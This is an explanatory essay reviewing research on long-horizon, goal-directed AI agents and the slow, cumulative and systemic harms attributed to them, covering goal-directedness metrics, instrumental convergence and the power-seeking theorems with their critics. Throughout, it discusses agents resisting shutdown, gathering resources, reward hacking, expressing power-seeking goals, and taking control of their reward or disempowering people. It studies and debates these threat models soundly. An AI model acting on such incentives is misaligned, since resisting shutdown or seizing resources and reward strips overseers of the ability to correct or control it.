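# Goal-directed AI systems that plan far ahead, and the slow, cumulative and system-wide harms attributed to them

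## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person and works toward it through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or placing orders, without instructions for every step. Most agents now in use combine a large language model, which learns from a very large amount of text to generate more, with software that lets the model use tools and keep notes. Some older goal-directed systems use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Companies use these systems to cool data centres and to choose what social-media users see next.

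Some researchers hold that systems of this sort can do damage that is hard to see on any single day. Their claim is a chain of three links:

1. A system pursues an objective persistently.
2. Pursuing it over a long period leads the system to gather resources or to change its surroundings.
3. The resulting harm arrives late, adds up from small effects, or spreads across a market, an institution or a society.

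Each link can fail separately. An agent may drop its task halfway, in which case it isn't persistent. An agent that spends three days on a mathematical proof is persistent, but it may need nothing beyond the computer it started with. A cooling controller's job is to change its surroundings, and it may do so all day without harming anyone.

Slow, cumulative and system-wide harms can also occur without an AI system that plans far ahead. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) list mental-health problems, political polarisation and fake news among the harms to which social media may contribute, but acknowledge that many of these involve no algorithm with a long time horizon. A slow, widespread harm is therefore weak evidence on its own that such a system caused it.

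The question has become practical because agents now work for long stretches and in large groups. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They found that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a long-running swarm of agents that the software company Cursor set to build a web browser from scratch. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning a proof that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of agents had written the first such proof, which the AI company Anthropic published in September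 2026. Both projects are relevant to persistence, but neither is an example of harm.

### Goal-directedness and planning horizon

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system behaves as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective. This wording closely follows Chan and colleagues. The "as if" makes the definition depend on the system's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it.

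MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number. They compare two ways of predicting what a system will do: assuming that it is optimising some goal, and assuming that it acts at random. The more the goal helps the prediction, the more goal-directed the system. In their example a mouse stands between two squares, sees cheese on one of them and moves left or right. An observer who assumes random movement gives each direction a probability of one half, and the logarithm of that probability is about −0.69. Suppose the mouse in fact goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction that the cheese hypothesis can supply is then 0.8 for one direction and 0.2 for the other, with an average logarithm of

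$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

The difference between the two figures, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each further decision can add evidence. Comparing raw scores from short and long tasks therefore makes little sense.

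This measure does not separate effort from ability. A poor navigator that tries hard and a good one that barely tries could leave the same tracks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by defining goal-directedness as the share of its own abilities that a system puts to use:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}$$

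Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and can first measure the blocks roughly. If random picks give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16 cm, it scores 0.5 because it achieved half the possible gain. Everitt and colleagues ran tasks of this type on eight models in the spring of 2025. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it does show that a system can have the ability to do something and still not persist in it.

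Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, find no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. In one of their tests, a language model had to cross a grid to a goal square, and the grid also held a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. The moves alone do not show whether it had a second goal of collecting keys or made a mistake.

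Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the mouse might want the cheese now or tomorrow. Each description fits the same behaviour, and the score depends on which one the observer chooses. The objection seems right about systems whose goals an observer must guess, but it has less force where the objective is on record. A firm that sets a program to maximise revenue knows what it asked for and only has to find out how consistently the program's behaviour serves that goal.

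None of this implies consciousness, and verbs such as "pursue" are shorthand for what a computation does. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe a robot that crosses a room and carries out complex tasks there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. Chan and colleagues also set experience and consciousness aside.

A system's planning horizon is how far ahead consequences can lie and still affect its choices. It too comes in degrees, and in reinforcement learning the designer can often set it with a single number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ. The system multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. For example, an action might reduce reward by 1 unit now and add 2 units fifty steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later gain is worth $2 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.01$ now, so a system that maximises discounted reward rejects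 the action. With the same objective but γ = 0.99, the gain is worth $2 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 1.21$, so the system takes the action.

Gathering resources usually means giving something up now for a later benefit, so the claim depends heavily on how far ahead a system plans. Bostrom (2012) makes the same connection in *The Superintelligent Will*, listing a very high discount rate among the reasons even an extremely capable agent might not bother to develop a technology.

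Agents built on language models give their users no such number, and the labels applied to them can mislead. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, requires "long-term planning" for inclusion, but in practice its test is whether an agent can reliably make three tool calls by itself and work from a high-level task description. That bar is sensible for a catalogue of products but very low for the claim at issue here. The time horizon that METR reports for a model is the length of task the model can finish, measured in skilled people's working time. This is different from how far ahead the model plans, because a model could in principle finish a day-long task while choosing every step for its effect on the next few minutes.

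### Four kinds of harm

Writers on the subject often conflate "delayed", "cumulative", "compounding" and "systemic" harms. A bank fee in a hypothetical market of ten banks, each with 100,000 customers, can illustrate the differences.

| Kind of harm | The fee | Total after 1 year | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | One charge of $120 at the end of year ten | $0 per customer | $120 per customer |
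| Cumulative | $1 every month | $12 per customer | $120 per customer |
| Compounding | $1 in the first month, then 2% more each month | $13.41 per customer | $488 per customer |
| Systemic | $1 every month, at all ten banks | $12 million across the market | $120 million across the market |

Delayed harm appears well after the action that caused it. For example, a bank writes a $120 charge into a contract, and the customer's statements show nothing wrong until the charge falls due ten years later. Cumulative harm is the sum of many small effects. If the bank instead takes a dollar a month, the customer loses the same $120 over ten years. The loss starts in the first month, but no single dollar is worth a complaint.

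Compounding harm grows in proportion to its present size, so earlier harm makes later harm larger. In the first year the rising fee costs only $1.41 more than the flat one, a gap that an auditor could easily put down to noise. By the tenth year the customer has paid about four times as much. In writing about agents, "compounding" also describes how the chance of finishing a task correctly falls as the number of steps grows. This second sense is about errors, which may make an agent fail at its task without injuring anyone.

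Systemic harm is embedded across a market, an institution or a society and reaches people beyond those a system deals with. The harm from the fee becomes systemic when all ten banks adopt it, because customers can no longer escape it by switching, and people who never dealt with the bank that started it also pay. Size alone does not make the harm systemic, since one very large bank could also collect $12 million a year. This pattern is easier to produce with AI products because many are built on the same few models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a harmful behavior in one family could appear at many firms at once.

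The categories overlap, since a single fee could start late, compound and spread to every bank. But each category requires different evidence. Proving delay requires a dated cause, proving compounding requires a growth rate, and proving systemic harm requires data from outside the firm.

### Environment shaping and reward hacking

The middle link in the chain is environment shaping, which means changing the people, data, markets or infrastructure around a system in ways that make its objective easier to meet. For example, a video recommender rewarded for viewing time can find videos that suit a user's present tastes, or it can shift those tastes toward material that holds attention more reliably. Changing tastes takes time and increases viewing time only later, so a recommender with a short horizon gains little from it. Chan and colleagues cite several studies showing that recommenders with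 long horizons have an incentive to change users' preferences, beliefs or psychology. An incentive here means only that the behaviour would score well. Whether a particular recommender has learned it must be tested, and in 2023 Chan and colleagues described measuring it in live products as an open problem.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers did not intend. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, describes a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If the robot's goal is to make the counter as large as possible, running a small routine that adds to the counter works better than playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

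The two ideas can overlap, as when a system gets a good score by altering the people who score it. But the chess robot's trick takes one step, needs no foresight and changes nothing else in the world. Reports of reward hacking are common in AI research, but most do little to support the three-link claim unless the trick also unfolds over time or changes something outside the program.

### Two explanations

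The sociotechnical account is one explanation of how persistent pursuit of a goal could lead to slow or widespread harm. It attributes the harm to the way a system interacts with institutions, incentives and people. The account comes from research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computing, a field that had already documented damage from much simpler software in hiring, policing, health care and finance. Chan and colleagues extended that work to agents. They argue that a system that makes only low-stakes decisions can still do serious harm in aggregate, because firms have commercial reasons to deploy it widely and few rules prevent them from doing so. They also insist that calling a system an agent does not reduce the responsibility of the humans who build and deploy it.

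The other answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Omohundro again uses the chess robot as his example. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so a capable enough robot would resist being switched off.

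Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual form, and later mathematical work on power-seeking made parts of it precise. He also warned against reading "drive" as a felt urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, and nobody supposes that they have a drive to do so. Popular retellings tend to drop the conditions in his version. The argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future, and an agent that cannot easily acquire resources may find that getting more is not worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent will use unsafe means toward a distant goal only if it is excessively goal-directed, whereas much of ordinary ethics asks for partial goal-directedness, such as making money without committing fraud.

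Both explanations could apply to a single case, but they lead to different predictions. If instrumental convergence is the main cause of the harms, lengthening a system's planning horizon should produce more resource-gathering even when the market and the rules around it stay the same. If the sociotechnical account explains most of the harms, the same program with the same horizon should cause much more harm in one institutional setting than in another.

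## The sociotechnical argument of Chan and colleagues, 2023

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, presented their paper in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They argue that developers do not fully control what their programs do. In machine learning, developers typically supply an objective and a training method, and find out only afterwards how the program meets the objective. A program can therefore surprise its developers even if it has no bugs, so Chan and colleagues treat agency and bugs as separate sources of harm.

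### Four characteristics, each a matter of degree

They name four characteristics that tend to make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective.
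- **Long-term planning:** how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, to make predictions over a long period, or both.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the user no longer decides which papers matter. They call a factory robot autonomous but not an agent because, although it may run unattended for a long time, it stays within the factory and affects only the product it is making.

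Chan and colleagues chose a scale over a yes-or-no definition because philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists mean different things by agency. A scale lets them compare systems without settling that dispute, but they give no rule for combining the four characteristics. For example, a trading program might follow fixed instructions but place orders without approval, while an AI research assistant might devise its own methods but only write reports. The paper gives no way to decide which is more agentic. This is a problem for their proposal to bar systems above some threshold of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and health care.

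The definition of long-term planning is also loose enough to include a program that carries out forty dependent steps in ten minutes, even if it plans only a short way ahead.

### Why they expected more agency

Chan and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI systems to become more agentic. More agentic systems need less human labour, and they can search a wider range of solutions because nobody restricts them to a known method. Armed forces may fear losing to rivals that don't wait for human decisions. Researchers, companies and countries compete for prestige. The rules then under discussion in Europe and Britain classified AI by its uses and did not restrict the development of agents. Finally, agency may emerge without anyone planning it. For example, adding "let's think step by step" to a request greatly improved language models' sequential reasoning, which is useful in long tasks.

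Chan and colleagues also considered the objection that deployed AI often doesn't work, which might put buyers off. They expected hype and heavy investment to overcome this, and they seem to have been right about adoption. *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a survey in which 35 per cent of organisations across 116 countries had begun to use agentic systems. It also reports military experiments in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. This evidence fits the forecast but doesn't show which of the five reasons mattered most.

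The forecast on regulation needs more qualification. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, so official bodies have at least started to define agentic AI. The paper finds that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how developers build an agent around it.

Emergence may be the weakest of the five reasons. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A better model may be able to shop without help, but a developer can still make it ask for approval before each purchase.

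### Two mechanisms for slow, widespread harm

The first mechanism is aggregation, in which many low-stakes decisions add up to serious harm. This happens only if the small effects mostly go in the same direction, a condition that Chan and colleagues leave implicit. Suppose a program that screens job applications lowers one group's chance of an interview from 10 to 9 per cent. No applicant could detect the difference, but across a million applications from that group, it would mean 10,000 fewer interviews.

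The screening program needs no foresight. It could score each application in a fraction of a second and keep no record of it. Most of the systemic harms that Chan and colleagues cite, including unfair hiring, lost privacy and environmental damage from computing, don't require foresight either. Their example of rent-setting software shows that scale matters, but not that the software planned ahead. They concede the point for social media and accept that their concerns overlap with older research on automated decisions. The way small harms add up is a good reason to monitor any widely deployed decision system, but it gives little reason to single out systems that plan over long periods.

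The second mechanism, a recommender's incentive to change its users, does depend on the planning horizon. Experiments on such incentives support this reasoning, and by 2023 Meta, YouTube and Spotify had all deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning. But Chan and colleagues cite no measurement of a live recommender changing its users for this reason, so their paper gives good grounds to suspect the mechanism without confirming it.

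Chan and colleagues note that a simple predictive algorithm may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how its developers train it. This risk depends on more than the planning horizon, so an auditor who checked only the discount factor could miss it.

### Two routes to collective disempowerment

Chan and colleagues then describe two ways people can lose collective self-governance, meaning their capacity to decide together how to run their community.

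In one, power passes away from all people. A government might knowingly hand over a function such as setting taxes. Power could also drain away through many separate decisions, as each firm or agency delegates a little more for its own benefit and finds its own share of the risk too small to worry about. Taking control back could then be hard for three reasons:

1. People may have failed to state the right objective.
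2. A system trained on the right objective may still behave differently in a new environment.
3. An explanation of one decision may reveal little about the plan behind a long series of them.

The third difficulty matters even if the system governs well. Chan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that political authority is legitimate only if people can know why it decides as it does. Long-term planning makes this harder, because a longer plan is harder to reconstruct from single decisions. Apart from their discussion of recommenders, this is the only point where long-term planning adds something distinct to their argument. Research on gradual disempowerment has since taken up this line of argument.

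In the other, power concentrates in a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors. Large industrial laboratories already produce most large-scale results in machine learning, and more capable agents would let them extend their products to work that software couldn't previously do, such as running a business. Nearly all leading agents rely on three families of models, which is consistent with this. However, a company can gain power from a popular product regardless of how far ahead the product plans, so concentration alone is weak evidence of the effects of long-term planning.

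Which route is more likely seems to depend on whether the builders can control their agents. Wide delegation to agents gives the builders more power if they can, but otherwise they lose power along with everyone else.

### Instrumental goals under "harms yet to be identified"

Chan and colleagues end their account of harm with reward hacking and instrumental goals, under the heading "Harms Yet To Be Identified". Their example of reward hacking is a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in circles, which earned a high score without finishing the race. For instrumental goals, they cite a 2022 study in which Perez and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model express certain goals more often, such as gaining wealth and persuading its operator not to shut it off. Apparently, nobody had instructed the model to express these goals.

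Chan and colleagues warn against overstating this result, since expressing a desire to pursue a goal is different from pursuing it. The warning still applied in 2026, when Arghal and colleagues wrote that evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems remained limited and often anecdotal.

The placement also shows that the argument depends little on instrumental convergence. Even if no AI system ever sought money or power for itself, biased screening programs could still keep people from getting interviews, and governments could still delegate too much to AI.

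### Does talk of agency excuse people?

One objection is that calling software an agent distracts attention from the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues reply that an employee also acts independently, yet the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when that employee causes harm. They add that blame shouldn't stop at individual developers, because company culture and economic pressure shape what developers do.

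The objection seems right in principle. An employer has to choose staff carefully because they will act unsupervised. But the objection is also a prediction about how people react, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments relevant to that prediction. Participants from Britain and the United States read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

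| Version of the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money and orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The fall from 87 to 50 only weakly supports the objection, because ordering a crime is worse than only asking for money. A more troubling result came when Carro and Lagnado retold the middle version with the AI split into a language model that planned and an "agentic tool" that acted. Average blame on the user fell to 28, even though the user's conduct was the same.

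When the story included a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the developer's causal role about as highly as the AI's. Their ratings of the user fell, and their ratings of the AI hardly changed. So the way a story presents an AI system can reduce the blame on its user, while its developer still receives substantial blame. The employment analogy describes what courts should do, but it doesn't protect them from this effect.

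### Does the argument treat technology as destiny?

Critics might call the forecast of ever more agentic systems technological determinism, the view that technology develops along an inevitable path and carries society with it. They might also object that such forecasts remove the reason to regulate and leave out the social causes of harm. Chan and colleagues answer that people can campaign to ban a technology and also study how to limit its damage in case the campaign fails. They insist that handing power to machines would be a collective human choice.

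Chan and colleagues' reply is convincing on social causes, since four of their five reasons for expecting more agency in AI systems concern money, military rivalry, prestige and law. It is less convincing on inevitability, because elsewhere they expect current barriers to be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy", and they give far more space to the forces that favour deployment than to cases in which people stopped a technology. Readers could easily conclude that resistance is futile, even though Chan and colleagues say otherwise.

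### Later use and revision

Later in 2023, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, cited Chan and colleagues for the idea that agency is a matter of degree, but listed different characteristics. It also described another source of systemic harm, one that doesn't require long-term planning. Suppose a lender's chatbots fail 1 per cent of the time and a few employees handle those cases. If a shared flaw disables every chatbot at once, lending stops.

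Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used the original four characteristics to decide which systems to include in *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of 67 systems. They excluded any system that was not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. A year later, Staufer and colleagues revised the criteria for the next edition and dropped goal-directedness as a separate criterion.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the crucial characteristic of a goal is its complexity, not the time it takes. Turning off a light is simpler than setting a national interest rate because the second involves many more choices and trade-offs. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, keeps the scale but adds minimum requirements: a system must measurably change its environment, pursue goals through several steps and track the state of its surroundings. Bent also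 adds "temporal coherence", which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe as logical consistency across memory, context and intent.

| Work | Characteristics | What became of long-term planning |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | Long time horizons are one example of a complex environment |
| Casper and colleagues | The original four | Reworded as making a plan and carrying it out step by step |
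| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Goal complexity takes its place |
| Bent | Environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity, temporal coherence | Consistency over time becomes a separate item |
| Staufer and colleagues | Autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction, generality | Becomes part of goal complexity |

These revisions make sense for people who catalogue products or write rules for them, but they make it harder to test the link between long horizons and slow harm, because none of the lists measures how far ahead consequences affect a system's choices. A researcher couldn't use either index to separate long-horizon agents from short-horizon ones and compare the harm they cause.

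Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, make the more basic criticism that some recent definitions, including Chan and colleagues', still rely on undefined terms such as "action" and "goal". Miehling and colleagues' own definition requires a system to act toward an objective, to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt. They also argue that a group of simple agents, together with the people and tools around them, can have abilities that no member has alone. If so, rating agents one at a time could miss the source of a systemic harm, even if every rating were accurate.

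## The instrumental-convergence argument and the power-seeking theorems

Omohundro's 2008 paper and Bostrom's 2012 paper give similar lists of means that are useful for almost any goal. Both lists include survival, resources and keeping the present goal. An agent that wants to make many paperclips has reason to prevent anyone from changing it to want few, because it would then make fewer. Better reasoning and technology also help with almost any task.

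*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) retells a standard example in which an agent's only goal is to calculate digits of π. The goal isn't hostile to anyone, but the digits never end and more computers produce more of them, so the agent always has a reason to acquire another computer. An agent that had to find only the first thousand digits would have much less reason to do so.

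Bostrom combines the claim that certain means would raise an agent's chance of success with the claim that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the two. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that agents are likely to pursue a useful means therefore takes a separate argument, and the power-seeking theorems supply one for an idealised kind of agent.

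### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published version 2021) uses Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward. Turner and colleagues fix the states and actions, leave the reward function unspecified, and work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

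They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from state $s$ onward under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control which state it starts in. The fraction in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward, however far ahead the agent looks.

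Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

The proof uses a symmetry between reward functions. In a simple case, an agent that cares only about where it ends up can go left to state L or right to a choice between M and N. If a reward function makes L the best of the three, swapping the rewards of L and M makes the right path best. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and the functions that make N best also favour right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the reorderings of a reward function, in which the path with more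 options gets at least as many votes as the other.

Shutdown is like the left path because it leads to one permanent state. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other situations within reach. So if an agent maximises its average reward over the long run, most reorderings of any reward function make it best to avoid dying immediately, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthened the result for a small example environment, raising the minimum share of reorderings that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three quarters.

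### How the planning horizon changes the choice

A small example shows the effect of the discount factor. From its starting state, an agent can enter A and stay there forever. It can also enter a hub, B, and from there move to C, D or E and stay there forever. The designer draws the rewards for these five states independently from the same continuous distribution.

Entering A brings the reward $R_A$ at every step. Entering B brings $R_B$ once, and then the best of the three rewards beyond it, $M=\max(R_C,R_D,R_E)$, at every later step. After multiplying both totals by $1-\gamma$, the agent enters B when

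$$(1-\gamma)R_B+\gamma M>R_A.$$

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent compares $R_B$ with $R_A$ and chooses B half the time. As γ approaches 1, $R_B$ has a negligible effect on the choice, and the agent heads for whichever of A, C, D and E has the highest reward. That is A a quarter of the time, so the agent chooses B three quarters of the time.

If rewards are again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing B is $1/2+\gamma/4$. If a corridor of 20 states, each with its own random reward, replaces the hub, the agent must cross it before reaching C, D and E, and the probability becomes $1/2+\gamma^{20}/4$.

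| Discount factor | Chooses B, options one step beyond it | Chooses the corridor, options after 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 70.4% |

The power of B is 3/4 and that of A is 1/2 at every discount factor in between. A short-sighted agent at the fork could gain as much power by entering B as a far-sighted one, but it has less reason to seek it. The corridor is probably the better model of gathering resources, which tends to bring its benefits late, and in the corridor even the change from a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.99 makes a large difference.

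The theorems depend on the horizon in a similar way. Some hold for every discount factor, but only where the larger branch contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including the timing of each step. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition. Their more widely applicable results concern agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future.

### What the theorems do not show

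Turner and colleagues prove results about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They illustrate the difference with a lottery, where some choice of ticket would win, but nobody would say that a person buying one has the power to win. Similarly, an agent that hasn't discovered how to get from state B to C, D or E gains nothing from entering B. Turner and colleagues reasonably expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, because reinforcement learning aims to bring policies closer to optimal, but they haven't proved this.

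The theorems also give every reordering of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose an objective for a reason and usually discard a system that behaves badly in tests. Turner and colleagues accept this point too, but add that a designer may find it hard to specify a reward that creates no bad incentive.

An optimal agent doesn't always choose the option that gives it more power. In one counterexample, one path leads to three possible end states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first path gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best choice only when the end state that it alone reaches has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time.

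The largest gap in the argument is the step from keeping options open to harming people. The theorems do not prove this step, which is the one that matters most for slow or systemic harm. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, since a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures. In this case, keeping options open protects something people value. They also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they write that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

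### Tarsney: true, but of limited use for prediction

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the step-by-step rewards and uses decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events intervene and every path ends in a final outcome. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that an observer knows almost nothing about the agent's preferences. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about.

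He proves that if one option offers everything another offers and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. If the option widens the range of possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent takes it almost certainly and will even run a small risk to get it. Survival roughly fits the pattern, because a working agent can still choose to do nothing, which is the only possibility a destroyed agent has.

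But most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options in a way that predicts behaviour. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the rest at 1/6.

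| Agent's preferences | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| One good outcome, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An observer can't predict what an agent will choose without knowing how easily it is satisfied. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable wants protection from the worst case, while one that accepts very few wants a better chance at the best.

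Tarsney thinks an agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or pursuing power had very serious downsides. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can come close to absolute power, he expects the instrumental-convergence thesis to be relatively uninformative.

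The best reply to Tarsney is probably that safety depends on a few choices that his theorems come close to covering. Being switched off removes nearly all of an agent's options, and losing half its computing power removes many. He also remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But the reply works best when resistance has no downside for the agent. If operators are likely to notice an agent that resists and stop giving it work, resistance also removes options, and the theorems are no longer enough to predict what the agent will do. Tarsney's caution seems right for commercial agents that depend on their operators for access and money.

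### Thorstad: the risk argument needs a stronger claim

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe must show that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It isn't enough to show that agents would pursue power, and he finds that the leading arguments don't establish the stronger claim.

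One of those arguments is informal and starts from misalignment, which means having goals that people didn't intend or don't want. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. He accepts that simple agents have learned the wrong goals. For example, one agent collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. But he doubts that systems trained on nearly all of human writing will do the same, and reports that GPT-4o, when he asked, refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence for his view, since a model can answer a direct question correctly and still break a rule while working on a task.

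He makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues:

1. It concerns resistance to shutdown. Such resistance would make a dangerous agent harder to stop, but it doesn't show that agents will want to disempower anyone in the first place.
2. A designer could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the logic of the vote, most agents should go there. If that sounds absurd because all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to behaviour all along.
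3. Reordering an agent's values reveals little about the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers is easy on paper, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up with the swapped values.

A defender can answer the Dreamland objection by counting only differences that matter to the agent's goal. If the goal concerns the outside world, all of Dreamland counts as a single outcome, just as shutdown does, while an active agent can still bring about many outcomes. This answer seems sound, but it assumes that the goal does concern the outside world. It therefore partly concedes the wider point, made by both Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that a theory with almost no assumptions about goals can't predict dangerous behaviour.

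A stronger reply builds on the bank robbery example, in which Thorstad refrains because he has several goals that restrain one another. A company that trains an agent hard on one measurable objective may weaken that restraint, and if many companies train many agents, a few failures could be enough to do serious damage. This reply shows that the danger is possible but not that it is likely, because how often training has this effect is an empirical question. Thorstad therefore seems right that the leading defences fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But his objections mostly leave open the possibility of slow and cumulative harm, which requires much less. An agent that takes a little more than its share every day can do damage without trying to rule humanity.

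### Cohen and colleagues: regulating the horizon itself

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues tied the danger directly to long-term planning. They were most concerned about reinforcement-learning agents that plan over a long period far more effectively than people do. If people can withhold such an agent's reward, and the agent maximises long-run reward, it has a strong incentive to take control of the reward from them if it gets the opportunity. They extended the argument to "long-term planning agents" in general.

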